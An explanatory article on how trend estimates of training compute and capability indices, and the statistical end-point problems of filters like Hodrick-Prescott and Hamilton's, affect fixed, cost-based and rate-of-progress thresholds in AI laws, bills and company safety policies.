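# How Trend Estimation Affects AI Governance Thresholds

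## Which AI rules depend on a trend

An AI governance threshold is a value of a measured quantity at which a law or company policy imposes duties on the developer of an AI model. The measured quantity, or indicator, is usually the amount of computation used to train the model. Some rules use the cost of training instead, and a few use a measure of what the model can do. All of these indicators have grown very fast, so anyone who writes a threshold rule needs some view of the trend, meaning the smooth path through the indicator's past values. They may use the trend only once, to pick a number that will still make sense in three years, or they may write it into the rule itself, for instance by imposing a duty when progress is twice as fast as it was earlier.

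A trend is an estimate, and it changes with the method, the starting date, the models counted and the data that arrive later. There is little research on how this affects AI rules. Economists have studied the general problem much more closely, because central banks and bank regulators have relied on trend-based indicators for decades.

### Units, trends and revisions

Training compute is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. Each one is a single calculation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers with decimals. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, compares a FLOP count to the distance a car has travelled. A chip's speed is a separate quantity, measured in operations per second. FLOP counts are so large that people write them as powers of ten. 10^25 is a 1 followed by 25 zeros, and 10^26 is ten times as much, or one order of magnitude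 more.

The same article estimates that the training compute of notable models and frontier models (the most advanced of their time) grew by a factor of four to five per year between 2010 and May 2024. Growth by a constant factor curves upward on an ordinary chart but forms a straight line on a logarithmic one, where each step up the axis is one order of magnitude, or a factor of ten. Analysts therefore fit their trends to the logarithm and often state growth in orders of magnitude per year. Growth of four to five times a year is 0.6 to 0.7 orders of magnitude, so at that pace the frontier gains a full order in 17 to 20 months. Doubling the pace on this scale turns fourfold yearly growth into sixteenfold growth, because two years of progress fit into one.

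Suppose a regulator wants to know how fast the largest training runs are growing. At the end of year 4, the largest known runs from years 1 to 4 used 10^24, 10^24.5, 10^25 and 10^25.5 FLOP. A straight line fitted to the logarithms rises by 0.5 per year, so compute grows about 3.2 times per year. This is a real-time estimate because it uses only the data available on the date of the decision. A year later, the developer of the year-4 model discloses that the run used 10^26 FLOP. A line fitted to the corrected figures rises by 0.65 per year, or growth of about 4.5 times per year. This is the revised estimate for the same date.

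A duty that begins when growth exceeds fourfold per year would not have applied under the estimate available at the time, but should have applied under the revised one. The revision also moves the date when the trend reaches 10^27 FLOP from three years ahead to less than two. However, a rule that covers every model above 10^25 FLOP covers the year-4 model under either estimate.

Some indicators also subtract the estimated trend from the current value. Statisticians call this detrending and the remainder the gap. In the example, the year-4 model is exactly on the real-time trend, so its gap is zero. After the correction, its gap is 0.15 orders of magnitude, or about 40 percent above the revised trend.

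### Fixed numbers

Most legal thresholds for AI models are fixed numbers. The EU AI Act, as reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and therefore poses systemic risk, once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The provider must then evaluate the model, mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The European Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, according to its *Article 51* page.

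California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its compute threshold at 10^26 operations and puts heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York and Illinois have closely related laws. The state laws apply a revenue test only to "large" frontier developers, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 also required reporting at 10^26 operations, or at 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. President Trump revoked the order on returning to office.

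People who set a fixed compute threshold have to consider the trend, even though the threshold itself doesn't include one. The EU's threshold of 10^25 covered existing models, including GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. The American threshold of 10^26 was meant for future systems. It was roughly five times the compute used to train GPT-4, and no known model had exceeded it when *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* was published. At the growth rate that article reports, training compute grows fivefold in about a year.

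Whether to change the threshold then depends on two trends. Growth in training compute is a reason to raise it, because more and more models exceed the threshold, including models that are no longer near the frontier. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably pass the EU's threshold within months. Algorithms are also improving, so a developer can reach a given capability with less compute each year. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research that estimates this improvement is equivalent to doubling training compute every nine months. If the rule is meant to catch that capability wherever it appears, this is a reason to lower the threshold. An official who updates the threshold needs estimates of both trends, and has to decide whether the rule is about the frontier or about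 a level of danger.

Lawmakers have given this job to different people on different terms. The table compares the two laws with the July 2026 text of the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a bill from Reps. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan that would set a federal threshold at 10^26 operations.

| Rule | Who may change the number | On what evidence | How often |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
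| EU AI Act, 10^25 | The European Commission, up or down, by delegated act | Technological developments, such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware | When necessary, with no fixed schedule |
| California SB 53, 10^26 | The legislature; the Department of Technology recommends changes | Technological developments, scientific literature, accepted standards | Recommendations every year, the first due by January 1, 2027 |
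| FRONTIER Act (bill), 10^26 | An Under Secretary of Commerce, upward only, by regulation | Algorithmic and hardware efficiency, development costs, inflation, effect on the developers covered | Review at least every two years |

A delegated act is secondary legislation through which the Commission can amend non-essential parts of an EU law. The AI Act requires the Commission to use one when the thresholds need to change to reflect the state of the art, but someone has to judge when a change is needed. In February 2026 an internal Commission note listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Two months later, Bertuzzi reported that the Commission had still not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one. In July, Parliament and the member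 states amended the Act, postponing many duties for high-risk systems but keeping the original timetable for the general-purpose model rules, as the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) notes.

An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have let the Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation, but the legislature removed that power and kept the decision for itself.

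The FRONTIER Act's procedure is the most detailed and the oddest of the three. The Under Secretary must consider advances in algorithmic efficiency, which can make smaller training runs dangerous, but may only raise the threshold. If the evidence supported a lower one, Congress would have to act. The reviews are also infrequent compared with the growth of frontier training compute. At four to five times per year, compute grows sixteen to twenty-five times between reviews two years apart, and a new threshold could take effect no earlier than 180 days after publication.

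Other American bills involve Congress more directly in changing the threshold. The bill from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal also uses 10^26 operations. It would let the Secretary of Energy propose a new definition, but only a joint resolution of Congress could put it into effect, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* would have required the Secretary of Commerce to send Congress recommended changes at least every two years. Such arrangements protect developers from sudden changes in their legal position, but they also make an outdated threshold likely to stay in force for a long time.

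### Frontier-connected thresholds

A frontier-connected threshold avoids the updating problem because it adjusts automatically. Such a rule might cover every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used for the largest model so far, rather than set a fixed number of FLOP. When someone trains a larger model, the threshold rises, and the rule stops covering older or smaller models that fall below it, without any decision by an official.

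The rule depends only on the compute estimate for the largest model, not on a growth rate, so an error in that estimate moves the threshold. In the example above, a tenth of the largest run is 10^24.5 FLOP as first estimated and 10^25 FLOP after the developer's correction. Because of that error, another company with a model at 10^24.8 FLOP would have spent a year under duties that did not apply to it on the revised figures.

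Connecting a threshold to the frontier also makes it harder for developers to predict whether a rule will cover them. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes one advantage of compute as an indicator: developers can estimate it before training starts. Under a frontier-connected rule, a developer can still estimate its own compute, but the threshold depends on what competitors train in the meantime, and competitors often keep those figures private.

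Neither the EU nor California sets a compute threshold relative to the frontier, but such relative standards are common in definitions. For its 2023 AI Safety Summit, the UK government described frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". The EU AI Act defines high-impact capabilities in a very similar way. Its 10^25 FLOP threshold is therefore best understood as a fixed stand-in for a standard that moves with the frontier, which is why the Commission has to keep it in line with the state of the art. In the American debate, proposals to cover models with more compute than any deployed system similarly became specific figures of 10^26 or 10^27 FLOP.

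### Cost thresholds

Cost thresholds are also fixed, in dollars, but the cost of a training run depends on prices as well as compute. The clearest example is the AI Kill Switch Act, introduced by Reps. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran in July 2026. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order powerful AI systems to be slowed or shut down. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes two tests for coverage. Training the system must cost more than $100 million in computing at U.S. cloud prices, and an operator that offers it to others must have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The department would have 90 days after enactment to write its rules. In late November the bill was still in committee.

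Under a test like this, a training run that the rule covers one year may not be covered the next. A run that costs $120 million at today's cloud prices costs $90 million after prices fall by a quarter. Falling prices raise the amount of compute a run can use without falling under the rule, even if no one decided to raise it.

The July text of the FRONTIER Act adds two tiers above its compute threshold, based on developers' actual spending and revenue. A "large" frontier developer has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the preceding 36 months and had revenue above $50 million. For a "very large" developer, the thresholds are $10 billion and $5 billion. The Under Secretary could raise these amounts through the same procedure as the compute threshold. Because the 36-month window moves forward every month, no one has to fit a trend to apply the test. But when spending grows, the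 most recent year still counts most. If a company's spending doubles every year, the last twelve months make up 57 percent of its three-year total. Developers in each tier must also meet every requirement of the tiers below (Office of Rep. Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026).

### Rate-of-progress thresholds

The trend matters most in rules that set a threshold on a growth rate. The EU AI Act and SB 53 contain no such threshold. The main examples are in AI companies' safety policies, and one is in a draft federal bill.

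Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a voluntary framework setting out the precautions the company will take as its models become more capable. One of its thresholds concerns AI that speeds up AI research itself. Version 3.0, of February 2026, described this as the ability to "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that the passage on doubling progress could refer either to the pace of progress in AI capabilities as a whole or to the productivity of researchers. In the policy's version log, Anthropic (2026) explains that version 3.1, of April 2, clarifies that the threshold means "doubling the rate of progress in aggregate AI capabilities". The entry for version 3.3, of May 26, lists no further change to this threshold.

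The clarification substantially changes what a company has to measure. Researchers who get twice as much done may still advance capabilities at less than twice the old pace, because progress also depends on chips, data and the time that experiments take. A company can study productivity by surveying its staff or measuring their output. To find out whether progress has doubled, it has to estimate the present growth rate and divide it by the rate for the baseline years of 2018 to 2024. The present rate has to come from the newest data and from some measure of aggregate capability, and capability has no natural unit like the FLOP.

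Anthropic alone decides when to change the threshold and on what evidence. It has published eight versions of the policy since September 2023, four of them between February and May 2026. It publishes a Risk Report assessing its models every three to six months, and since version 3.2 of the policy, its Long-Term Benefit Trust can request outside review of these reports. When it announced version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) wrote that preset capability levels had turned out far more ambiguous than it expected, and that it could not tell whether models that had approached thresholds had passed them. It had a related problem in 2024 with a required sixfold "scaling buffer", a safety margin measured in further scaling. It could not predict such a margin with confidence using its techniques, so it relied on observation and rough forecasts instead.

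The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a comparable threshold for AI self-improvement. Its "critical" level means fully automated AI research, which OpenAI would recognize in either of two ways: a research agent that outperforms human scientists, or a full generation of model improvement in one fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, sustained for several months. The second test measures how long a fixed amount of progress takes, while Anthropic's measures how much progress occurs in a fixed period. Someone must still judge what counts as a generation. Requiring the faster pace to last several months makes a false alarm from one quick release less likely, but it delays the result. A lower level, "high", is based on how much a model helps OpenAI's researchers compared with 2024, which is closer to the productivity reading that Anthropic ruled out. OpenAI,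 like Anthropic, writes and revises its own threshold.

The SAFE AI Act, a draft federal bill, would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, order developers to state limits on "the rate of growth in capabilities", or on the resources that go into building frontier models, and to stay within them. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), who quote this power from the discussion draft in *The strongest AI bills yet*, read it as enough to ban fully automated AI research. Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the bill on November 19 (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Most of the bill's measures would take effect only after 18 months. Neither it nor the other two main federal proposals, the FRONTIER Act and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, had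 become law by early December 2026.

A legal bound on capability growth would require the agency to choose a measure, a baseline and a period, and to defend those choices against a company whose product it was holding back. A bound on inputs would be easier to enforce, since a developer can count its planned compute. But it would be a weaker limit on capabilities, because better algorithms get more out of the same inputs.

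Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested a way to slow AI development that doesn't require a growth-rate estimate. Developers would adopt common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. They would agree not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a set milestone. Pachocki did not say where the first limit should be, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development*. The limit would be a fixed number, set on a measure of capability instead of compute.

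Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on November 30 for a "speed limit" on AI that builds better AI. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that the proposal includes a possible waiting period of 60 to 90 days before developers could use a powerful new model to create its successors. To enforce the wait, a regulator would need a start date, but it would also need some other threshold to decide which models are powerful enough to have to wait.

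## Why the newest part of a trend is the least certain

A trend estimate for a date in the middle of a series draws on the values before and after it. The newest date has no later values, so its estimate depends heavily on the newest value and changes as more data come in. The resulting error and instability are called end-point distortion. Its form depends on the method used to estimate the trend, and it is simplest to see with a straight line.

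### How much the last point counts

Suppose an analyst fits a straight line to n equally spaced points by least squares, which makes the sum of the squared vertical distances between the points and the line as small as possible. The height of the line at any date is then a weighted sum of all n values. A point's weight in the height of the line at its own date is

1/n + (its distance from the middle date)² / (the sum of those squared distances over all points).

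With eight points, the distances from the middle are 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5 steps on each side, and their squares add up to 42. The fourth and fifth points each have a weight of 1/8 + 0.25/42, or about 0.13. The last point has a weight of 1/8 + 12.25/42, or about 0.42. For a series of n points, the last point's weight is (4n − 2)/(n(n + 1)). In a long series this is close to 4/n, about four times the weight of a point in the middle.

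The eight weights at the last date rise in equal steps from −1/6 for the oldest point to 5/12 for the newest. The three newest weights add up to 1 and the other five add up to 0, so the estimate for that date depends heavily on the newest points. Later data reduce this dependence. Once seven more points have arrived, the eighth point is in the middle of fifteen, and its weight in the estimate for its own date falls from 0.42 to 0.07.

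Eight data points is a realistic number for a frontier AI trend. Anthropic fitted its baseline capability trend to eight models, according to a passage quoted in a reader's comment on *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an online analysis of the company's results.

The last value also pulls the fitted line towards itself, so its error looks smaller than it is. If the eighth value is 6 points too high, the line rises by 2.5 points at that date, and the error adds only 3.5 points to the gap between them. An error of e in the last of n values also changes the slope by 6e/(n(n + 1)) per step. That is e/12 with eight values and e with two, so a two-value slope moves twelve times as much as an eight-value one. In the previous section's compute example, the year-4 figure was 0.5 orders of magnitude too low, and by the same formula, correcting it raised the four-value slope by 6 × 0.5/20, or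 0.15.

Fitting a trend to more points makes the estimate steadier, but only by assuming that the old pace still holds. Suppose the true pace doubles in the last step. The last value then lies one extra step's growth above the old line, but the slope fitted to eight points rises by only a twelfth of the old growth rate. A longer fit shrinks a real change and an error by the same factor, and the analyst cannot tell from the newest value which of the two it reflects.

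### What filters do at the last date

Analysts often want a trend that can bend, so they use a filter, which is a rule for smoothing a series. A two-sided filter estimates the trend at each date from earlier and later data, while a one-sided filter uses only past data.

The simplest two-sided filter is a centred moving average, the mean of a value and an equal number of neighbours on either side. A five-point average needs two later values, so it gives no estimate for the two newest dates. The analyst can end the trend two dates early, forecast the missing values, or average only past ones. Averaging only past values makes the trend lag. If training compute grows by 0.65 orders of magnitude a year, the mean of the last five yearly values equals the trend of two years ago, which is 1.3 orders, or a factor of 20, below the current one. Forecasting avoids the lag, but the estimate changes when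 real values replace the forecasts. Statistical agencies face the same problem when they remove seasonal patterns from official data. *Linearisation with the TRAMO and RegARIMA models* explains that a symmetric filter cannot use its central weights at the ends of a series, so the most recent estimates are open to revision.

**The Hodrick-Prescott filter.** Robert Hodrick and Edward Prescott proposed the filter that economists use most. For data y and trend g, it chooses the values of g that minimise

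Σ (yₜ − gₜ)² + λ Σ [(gₜ − gₜ₋₁) − (gₜ₋₁ − gₜ₋₂)]².

The first sum measures how far the trend lies from the data. The second measures how much the trend's growth rate changes from one step to the next, and the smoothing parameter λ (lambda) sets how heavily those changes count. The trend approaches the data themselves as λ approaches zero, and a straight line as λ grows without limit.

Economists usually set λ to 1,600 for quarterly data. *Why You Should Never Use the Hodrick-Prescott Filter* (Hamilton, 2016) traces this value to a belief that, in one quarter, a large cyclical movement is about 5 percent and a large change in the trend's growth rate is about an eighth of a percent. The square of their ratio, (5 ÷ 1/8)², is 1,600. When Hamilton estimated λ from the data instead, the values for common economic series were near 1 or lower, which would smooth away almost nothing. Training compute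 and benchmark scores have no comparable convention, so two careful analysts could choose very different values.

With λ at 1,600, a value in the middle of a long series has a weight of 5.6 percent in the trend at its own date, while Hamilton's formulas imply a weight of about 20 percent at the last date. More smoothing doesn't remove the imbalance. For λ at 400,000, which bank regulators use, Karagedikli and Rummel (2020), in *Weighing up the Credit-to-GDP Gap*, calculated weights of 1.6 percent in the middle and 6.1 percent at the end. Heavy smoothing also keeps old data in the estimate. Values from 10, 20 and 30 quarters ago still have weights of 4.4, 2.8 and 1.5 percent, so if growth changed pace five years ago, the old pace still affects today's trend. Blöchl (2014), in *Reducing the Excess Variability of the Hodrick-Prescott Filter by Flexible Penalization*, proposes a more flexible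 penalty to counter the trend's excess movement in the latest periods.

An analyst can find out what the Hodrick-Prescott filter would have shown at each past date by running it on only the data up to that date and keeping the last value. Together, these values form the one-sided Hodrick-Prescott trend, so every value in it is an end point. Ganev (2020), in *Real-Time vs. Full-Sample Performance of One-Sided and Two-Sided HP Filters*, compared the two versions on the GDP of 27 EU countries and concluded that the one-sided filter spreads the end-point bias over the whole series instead of removing it.

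Hamilton's example is the American stock market. The two-sided trend is almost flat through the 2000s, so the crash of 2008 looks like a temporary fall. The one-sided trend rises in booms and drops in recessions, because an observer in early 2009 could not know that prices were about to recover and would have judged much of the fall permanent. Both trends are calculated correctly, but they differ because only the two-sided trend uses data from the recovery.

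*The Holt-Winters filter and the one-sided HP filter* (2022), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, shows that the one-sided HP trend corresponds closely to Holt-Winters smoothing. This method keeps a running estimate of the trend's level and growth rate and corrects each by its own fixed share of every forecasting error. At λ = 1,600, the shares are about 0.20 for the level and 0.02 for quarterly growth. A value 10 points above forecast therefore raises the trend by about 2 points and its growth by about 0.2 points a quarter, whether the difference comes from real progress or a data entry error.

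Because the one-sided trend always trails the data, its gap is close to the plain change in the series over a fixed number of past quarters. *Mind the Basel Gap* (Lof and Jylhä, 2019) studied this in a random walk, a series whose steps are unpredictable. At λ = 400,000, the gap had a correlation of 0.83 with the change over the last 16 quarters. At λ = 1,600, the closest match was the change over 4 quarters. The match became unreliable in simulations where the growth rate itself wandered. The median correlation was still about 0.80 at its highest, but in a tenth of the runs it was 0.35 or less. This matters for AI rules because a rate-of-progress threshold is supposed to detect a growth rate that changes over time.

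The one-sided filter isn't a faithful real-time copy of the two-sided one. Wolf, Mokinski and Schüler (2020), in *On adjusting the one-sided Hodrick-Prescott filter*, show that it leaves more slow movement in the gap while damping movements at every speed, including those it should extract. To match a two-sided filter with λ at 1,600, they lower λ to 650 and multiply the resulting gap by 1.1513. This corrects the average size of the gap but can't supply the missing later data.

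**The Hamilton filter.** Hamilton's alternative defines the trend as the value that one would have predicted some time ago. The analyst regresses each value on a constant and the four values that were the latest available h periods earlier:

yₜ₊ₕ = β₀ + β₁yₜ + β₂yₜ₋₁ + β₃yₜ₋₂ + β₄yₜ₋₃ + vₜ₊ₕ.

In Hamilton's method, the prediction is the trend and the remainder, v, is the gap. Hamilton recommends a horizon of h = 8 for quarterly data, or two years. For a random walk, the procedure reduces in a large sample to taking the change over h periods, yₜ₊ₕ − yₜ.

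In Hamilton's regression filter, the newest value affects the trend at the last date only through its small effect on the estimated coefficients. An error of 6 points in that value therefore appears almost in full in the gap, whereas the line fitted to eight points would absorb 2.5 points of it. *On the cyclical properties of Hamilton's regression filter* (Schüler, 2018) finds that the filter's estimates at the end of the sample are more robust than those of the Hodrick-Prescott filter, although it emphasises longer cycles.

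Hamilton's trend lags the data by design. In *Why You Should Never Use the Hodrick-Prescott Filter*, a reply to Hamilton's paper of the same title, Moura (2022) points out that the trend in stock prices follows every boom and crash with a delay of exactly eight quarters. Moura also objects that h is as arbitrary as λ. For a random walk, setting h to four quarters rather than eight cuts the variance of the gap in half. Moura also cites evidence that the gain in reliability at the end of the sample can be marginal in practice.

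A more basic problem with AI data is that there may be too few observations to estimate the regression. With eight yearly observations, a two-year horizon and four lags, only three dates have all the values needed for the regression, and three dates can't determine five coefficients. An analyst would instead have to compare the two-year change with the usual two-year change.

Studies of frontier AI often keep only the models that set a new record, so the series at each date is the highest score so far. Overestimates affect this running maximum more than underestimates, because a score that is too high can set a record, while a score that is too low usually drops out. Suppose several models have the same true capability and their measured scores have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 2 points. The best of three scores will be about 1.7 points too high on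 average, and the best of ten about 3.1 points too high. The measured frontier can therefore rise just because developers release more models.

The timing of releases also affects the estimated trend. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) prepares its data in four ways, one of which carries the best available score forward each day until a better model appears. If the frontier gains 15 points a year and a record comes every six months, the carried-forward score is on average three months, or nearly 4 points, behind. With a record every two months, it is just over 1 point behind, so when releases become more frequent, the shrinking lag looks like extra progress. Another version of the data avoids this by drawing straight lines between successive records. But each line needs a later record to end at, so the correction isn't available for the period since the newest record, where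 a real-time decision would need it most.

### From two slopes to a slope ratio

Analysts usually compare the present pace of progress with an earlier one by choosing a breakpoint, the date at which the fitted trend may bend, and estimating a slope on each side. The slope ratio is the later slope divided by the earlier one. A ratio of 1 means the pace hasn't changed, and a ratio of 2 means the indicator is rising twice as fast.

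Anthropic adopted this measure in April 2026 with its Claude Mythos Preview model. It applies the ratio to the AECI, its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. Anthropic takes the highest-scoring configuration of each model, drops models that don't advance the frontier, and calculates the ratio at three breakpoints, one for each of the three models before the latest. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports one of the results, in which growth rose from 15.5 points a year before the breakpoint to 28.8 after it, a ratio of 1.86.

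The slope ratio has no unit, so multiplying every score by ten doesn't affect it, but stretching the scale unevenly can change it. Suppose compute grows fourfold every year, from 1 unit to 4, 16, 64 and 256. On a logarithmic scale, the slope ratio is 1. On an ordinary scale, compute rises by 15 units in the first two years and by 240 in the next two, so the ratio is 16. For a capability index, a ratio of 2 means the index is rising by twice as many points per year as before. That is twice as much progress only if a point represents the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale.

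The arithmetic is simplest with one model after the breakpoint. Let the old trend rise by b points a year, and let the model at the breakpoint lie exactly on it. The next model comes t years later and scores d points above the old trend. It has gained bt + d points in t years, so

later slope = b + d/t, and slope ratio = 1 + d/(bt).

The interval t is in the denominator, so a short interval magnifies any error in d. The table shows a case in which the old trend of 15 points a year hasn't changed and the newest model's score is 3 points too high.

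| Months since the breakpoint | Error in the annual slope | Slope ratio (true value 1) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 18 points | 2.2 |
| 4 | 9 points | 1.6 |
| 6 | 6 points | 1.4 |
| 12 | 3 points | 1.2 |

When two releases are two months apart, an ordinary measurement error of 3 points is enough to make the pace of progress appear to double. The same error in the other direction would not show an equally large slowdown. A new model expected to gain 2.5 points would score half a point below the previous one, so it would not set a record and would be left out of the calculation. When releases are close together, a ratio that uses only frontier models is therefore more likely to give a false alarm than false reassurance.

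An error in the score of the model at the breakpoint affects both slopes. Suppose eight models released three months apart follow a trend of 15 points a year, but the eighth scores 2 points too low. The earlier slope falls to 14.3. If the ninth model is on the trend, the slope from the eighth to the ninth is 23, and the ratio of the later slope to the earlier one is 1.6, although the underlying trend hasn't changed. This is a good reason to try several breakpoints, as Anthropic does, but the results aren't independent because the newest model is always in the later segment.

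Anthropic also ran a walk-forward test to check for end-point distortion. It refitted the index at each past release date, using only the data available then, to see whether every new model looks like a break in the trend at first. If ordinary releases often produced a high ratio on their first day, another high ratio would be little evidence of a real break. With so few frontier models, though, the test can only roughly estimate how often false alarms occur.

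### A level shift or a faster trend

Even when a score is measured perfectly, the cause of a recent gain is still uncertain. A developer may have found one large improvement, after which progress continues at the old pace from a higher starting point (a level shift). Or progress may have become faster and stay faster. The difference is essential for a policy about AI that accelerates its own development, because compounding progress should keep rising further above the old trend, while a level shift raises scores only once.

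Suppose a frontier gains 15 points a year, with a new model every four months, and the breakpoint model scores 140. The next model should score 145, but it scores 150. Either a one-time jump of 5 points (a level shift) or a doubling of the pace would explain this. The table projects later scores under each explanation. The last column gives the slope ratio an analyst would calculate if the level shift were the true explanation, using a least-squares line through the breakpoint model and all later ones.

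| Months since the breakpoint | Old trend | Level shift | Doubled pace | Slope ratio under the level shift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 145 | 150 | 150 | 2.0 |
| 8 | 150 | 155 | 160 | 1.5 |
| 12 | 155 | 160 | 170 | 1.3 |
| 16 | 160 | 165 | 180 | 1.2 |

After four months, the two explanations predict the same score and the same slope ratio. Neither a filter nor a more precise benchmark can tell them apart, because the data that would distinguish them does not exist yet. From the second model on, the gap between their predicted scores grows by 5 points with each release. Under the level shift, the slope ratio then falls towards 1, but slowly, because the jump stays in the later segment and keeps steepening the fitted line.

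The number of further models an analyst needs to distinguish a level shift from a doubled pace depends on the measurement error. Suppose each score has an independent standard error of 2 points, about what Anthropic reported for Claude Mythos 5, whose 95 percent interval was eight points wide. The score would rise 5 points between the first and second new models under a level shift, and 10 points under a doubled pace. The standard error of that gain is 2.8 points, so the two predictions are 1.8 standard errors apart, and the result would be only suggestive. With two further models after the jump, the slope through the three new scores separates the explanations by 3.5 standard errors. With three further models, the separation is 5.6 standard errors.

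Two or three more models are therefore enough in this example, but they take another eight to twelve months to arrive. A smaller acceleration takes longer to detect. If the pace rises by half instead of doubling, the separations shrink to 0.9, 1.8 and 2.8 standard errors. More frequent releases help less than one might expect, because the two explanations' predictions have less time to diverge between releases.

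An analyst can also fit a curve that allows for both a one-time jump and a change in slope. One of Epoch AI's candidate curves does this by giving reasoning models, which work through a problem in written steps before answering, their own starting level and slope. This is fairer than allowing only the slope to change, which would turn any jump into faster growth. But the curve needs at least two reasoning models to estimate both quantities, and with exactly two it fits them perfectly, leaving no data to estimate the error.

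JDemetra+'s *User-defined outliers*, a guide to seasonal adjustment software for official statistics, distinguishes the level shift from the additive outlier, which is one abnormal value, and the transitory change, whose effect fades over several periods. In most series, the next few values would quickly expose an outlier, but a running maximum ignores any value below the previous high. If one model's score is 5 points too high, later models may fail to beat it, and the calculation then leaves out the scores that would reveal the mistake. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, for example, came after Mythos Preview but scored lower, so they left Anthropic's slope ratios unchanged. Anthropic still plotted them, and the plot showed that both lay on the older trend.

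The next model to advance the frontier, Mythos 5, was about as far above the old trend as Mythos Preview had been, and Anthropic concluded that the trend had "simply shifted up". The table supports this as the more likely reading, but it also shows that, with errors of this size, one more frontier model isn't enough to rule out a moderately faster pace.

### Four sources of revision

When an estimate for a past date changes, an analyst needs to know why, because different causes need different remedies. Orphanides and van Norden (2001), in *The Unreliability of Output Gap Estimates in Real Time*, worked out how to separate the causes. They studied the output gap, the difference between a country's economic output and its trend, which central banks use when they set interest rates. They collected vintages of American output data, each the dataset as it stood in a given quarter between 1965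 and 1997, and applied eight trend methods to them.

The study compared up to four estimates for each quarter. The real-time estimate uses the data as published at the time. The quasi-real estimate covers the same period but uses the corrected data published later, so it differs from the real-time estimate only because of data corrections. For methods that estimate a statistical model, a quasi-final estimate takes the model's parameters from the full dataset but applies them only to data up to that quarter. Its difference from the quasi-real estimate shows the effect of re-estimating the model. The final estimate uses the full dataset throughout, so its difference from the quasi-final estimate shows the effect of including data from later quarters.

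The revisions were about as large as the output gap itself. With the Hodrick-Prescott filter, the correlation between real-time and final gaps was only 0.49, and with five of the eight methods the two had opposite signs more than 40 percent of the time. The revisions came mainly from the unreliable trend at the end of the sample and less from data corrections, so Orphanides and van Norden concluded that better data alone would not make real-time estimates reliable. *The Reliability of Real Time Estimates of the Euro Area Output Gap*, which covers estimates from 1999 to 2006, attributes most of the uncertainty to unstable parameters and finds that data corrections matter more in the United States than in the euro area.

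For AI indicators, it is useful to separate four sources of revision.

**New observations** give what was the last point in the series data on both sides. This causes the revisions described so far, which would happen even without measurement error.

**Corrections to old data** change the past values themselves. They may matter more for AI than for national output, because many compute figures are outsiders' estimates that a developer can later overturn. Benchmark scores are also corrected. In June 2026, Anthropic re-ran a test of how much a model can speed up the training of a small language model, after finding that earlier runs had used different types of processor. Claude Opus 4.7's score rose from 34.8 to 50.7, while Claude Opus 4.6's barely changed. Uneven corrections like these alter the apparent pace of progress. Here, they raised Opus 4.7's measured improvement over its predecessor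 from 16 percent to 65 percent.

Re-estimating the whole index can change a model's score even when all of its test results stay the same. The ECI and AECI rely on item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates question difficulty and test-taker ability together. In a simple version, the chance of a correct answer depends on ability minus difficulty, and an older model that answers 73 percent of a benchmark correctly has an ability 1 unit above the benchmark's difficulty. If results from newer models lead the analyst to raise the difficulty estimate by 0.2, the older model's estimated ability also rises by 0.2. Such shifts change the slope of the trend if they affect only recent models, but not if they are the same for every model.

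Anthropic refits its index whenever it adds models, so old scores differ slightly from one report to the next. Anthropic says these changes are well within the error bars, but they matter more for a slope over a short interval than for a single score. For example, a 3-point change in one of two scores taken two months apart would fit within error bars of plus or minus 4 points, but it would change the slope between them by 18 points a year.

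**A changed method** means a change in any of the analyst's choices: the filter, the value of λ, the breakpoint, the starting date, or which models and benchmarks to include. Orphanides and van Norden kept each method fixed over time, so the revisions they measured don't include this source. A company or regulator that improves its method as it learns will have revisions from this source as well as the other three.

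Revisions from these sources can also cancel out. In the compute example, the developer's correction raised the slope from 0.50 to 0.65 orders of magnitude a year. If the largest run of year 5 also uses 10^26 FLOP, the slope falls to 0.55. If the analyst then fits only the last three years, the slope returns to 0.50. Someone who compared only the first and last reports would see no revision, although the data, the sample and the method had all changed. Only an analyst who has kept every vintage and can rerun the old method on the new data can tell these changes apart.

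Revisions also have no natural end. *The Federal Reserve's output gap* reports that the Fed's estimates of the gap can be revised substantially even after many years, and how reliable the real-time figures look depends partly on which later vintage the analyst treats as final.

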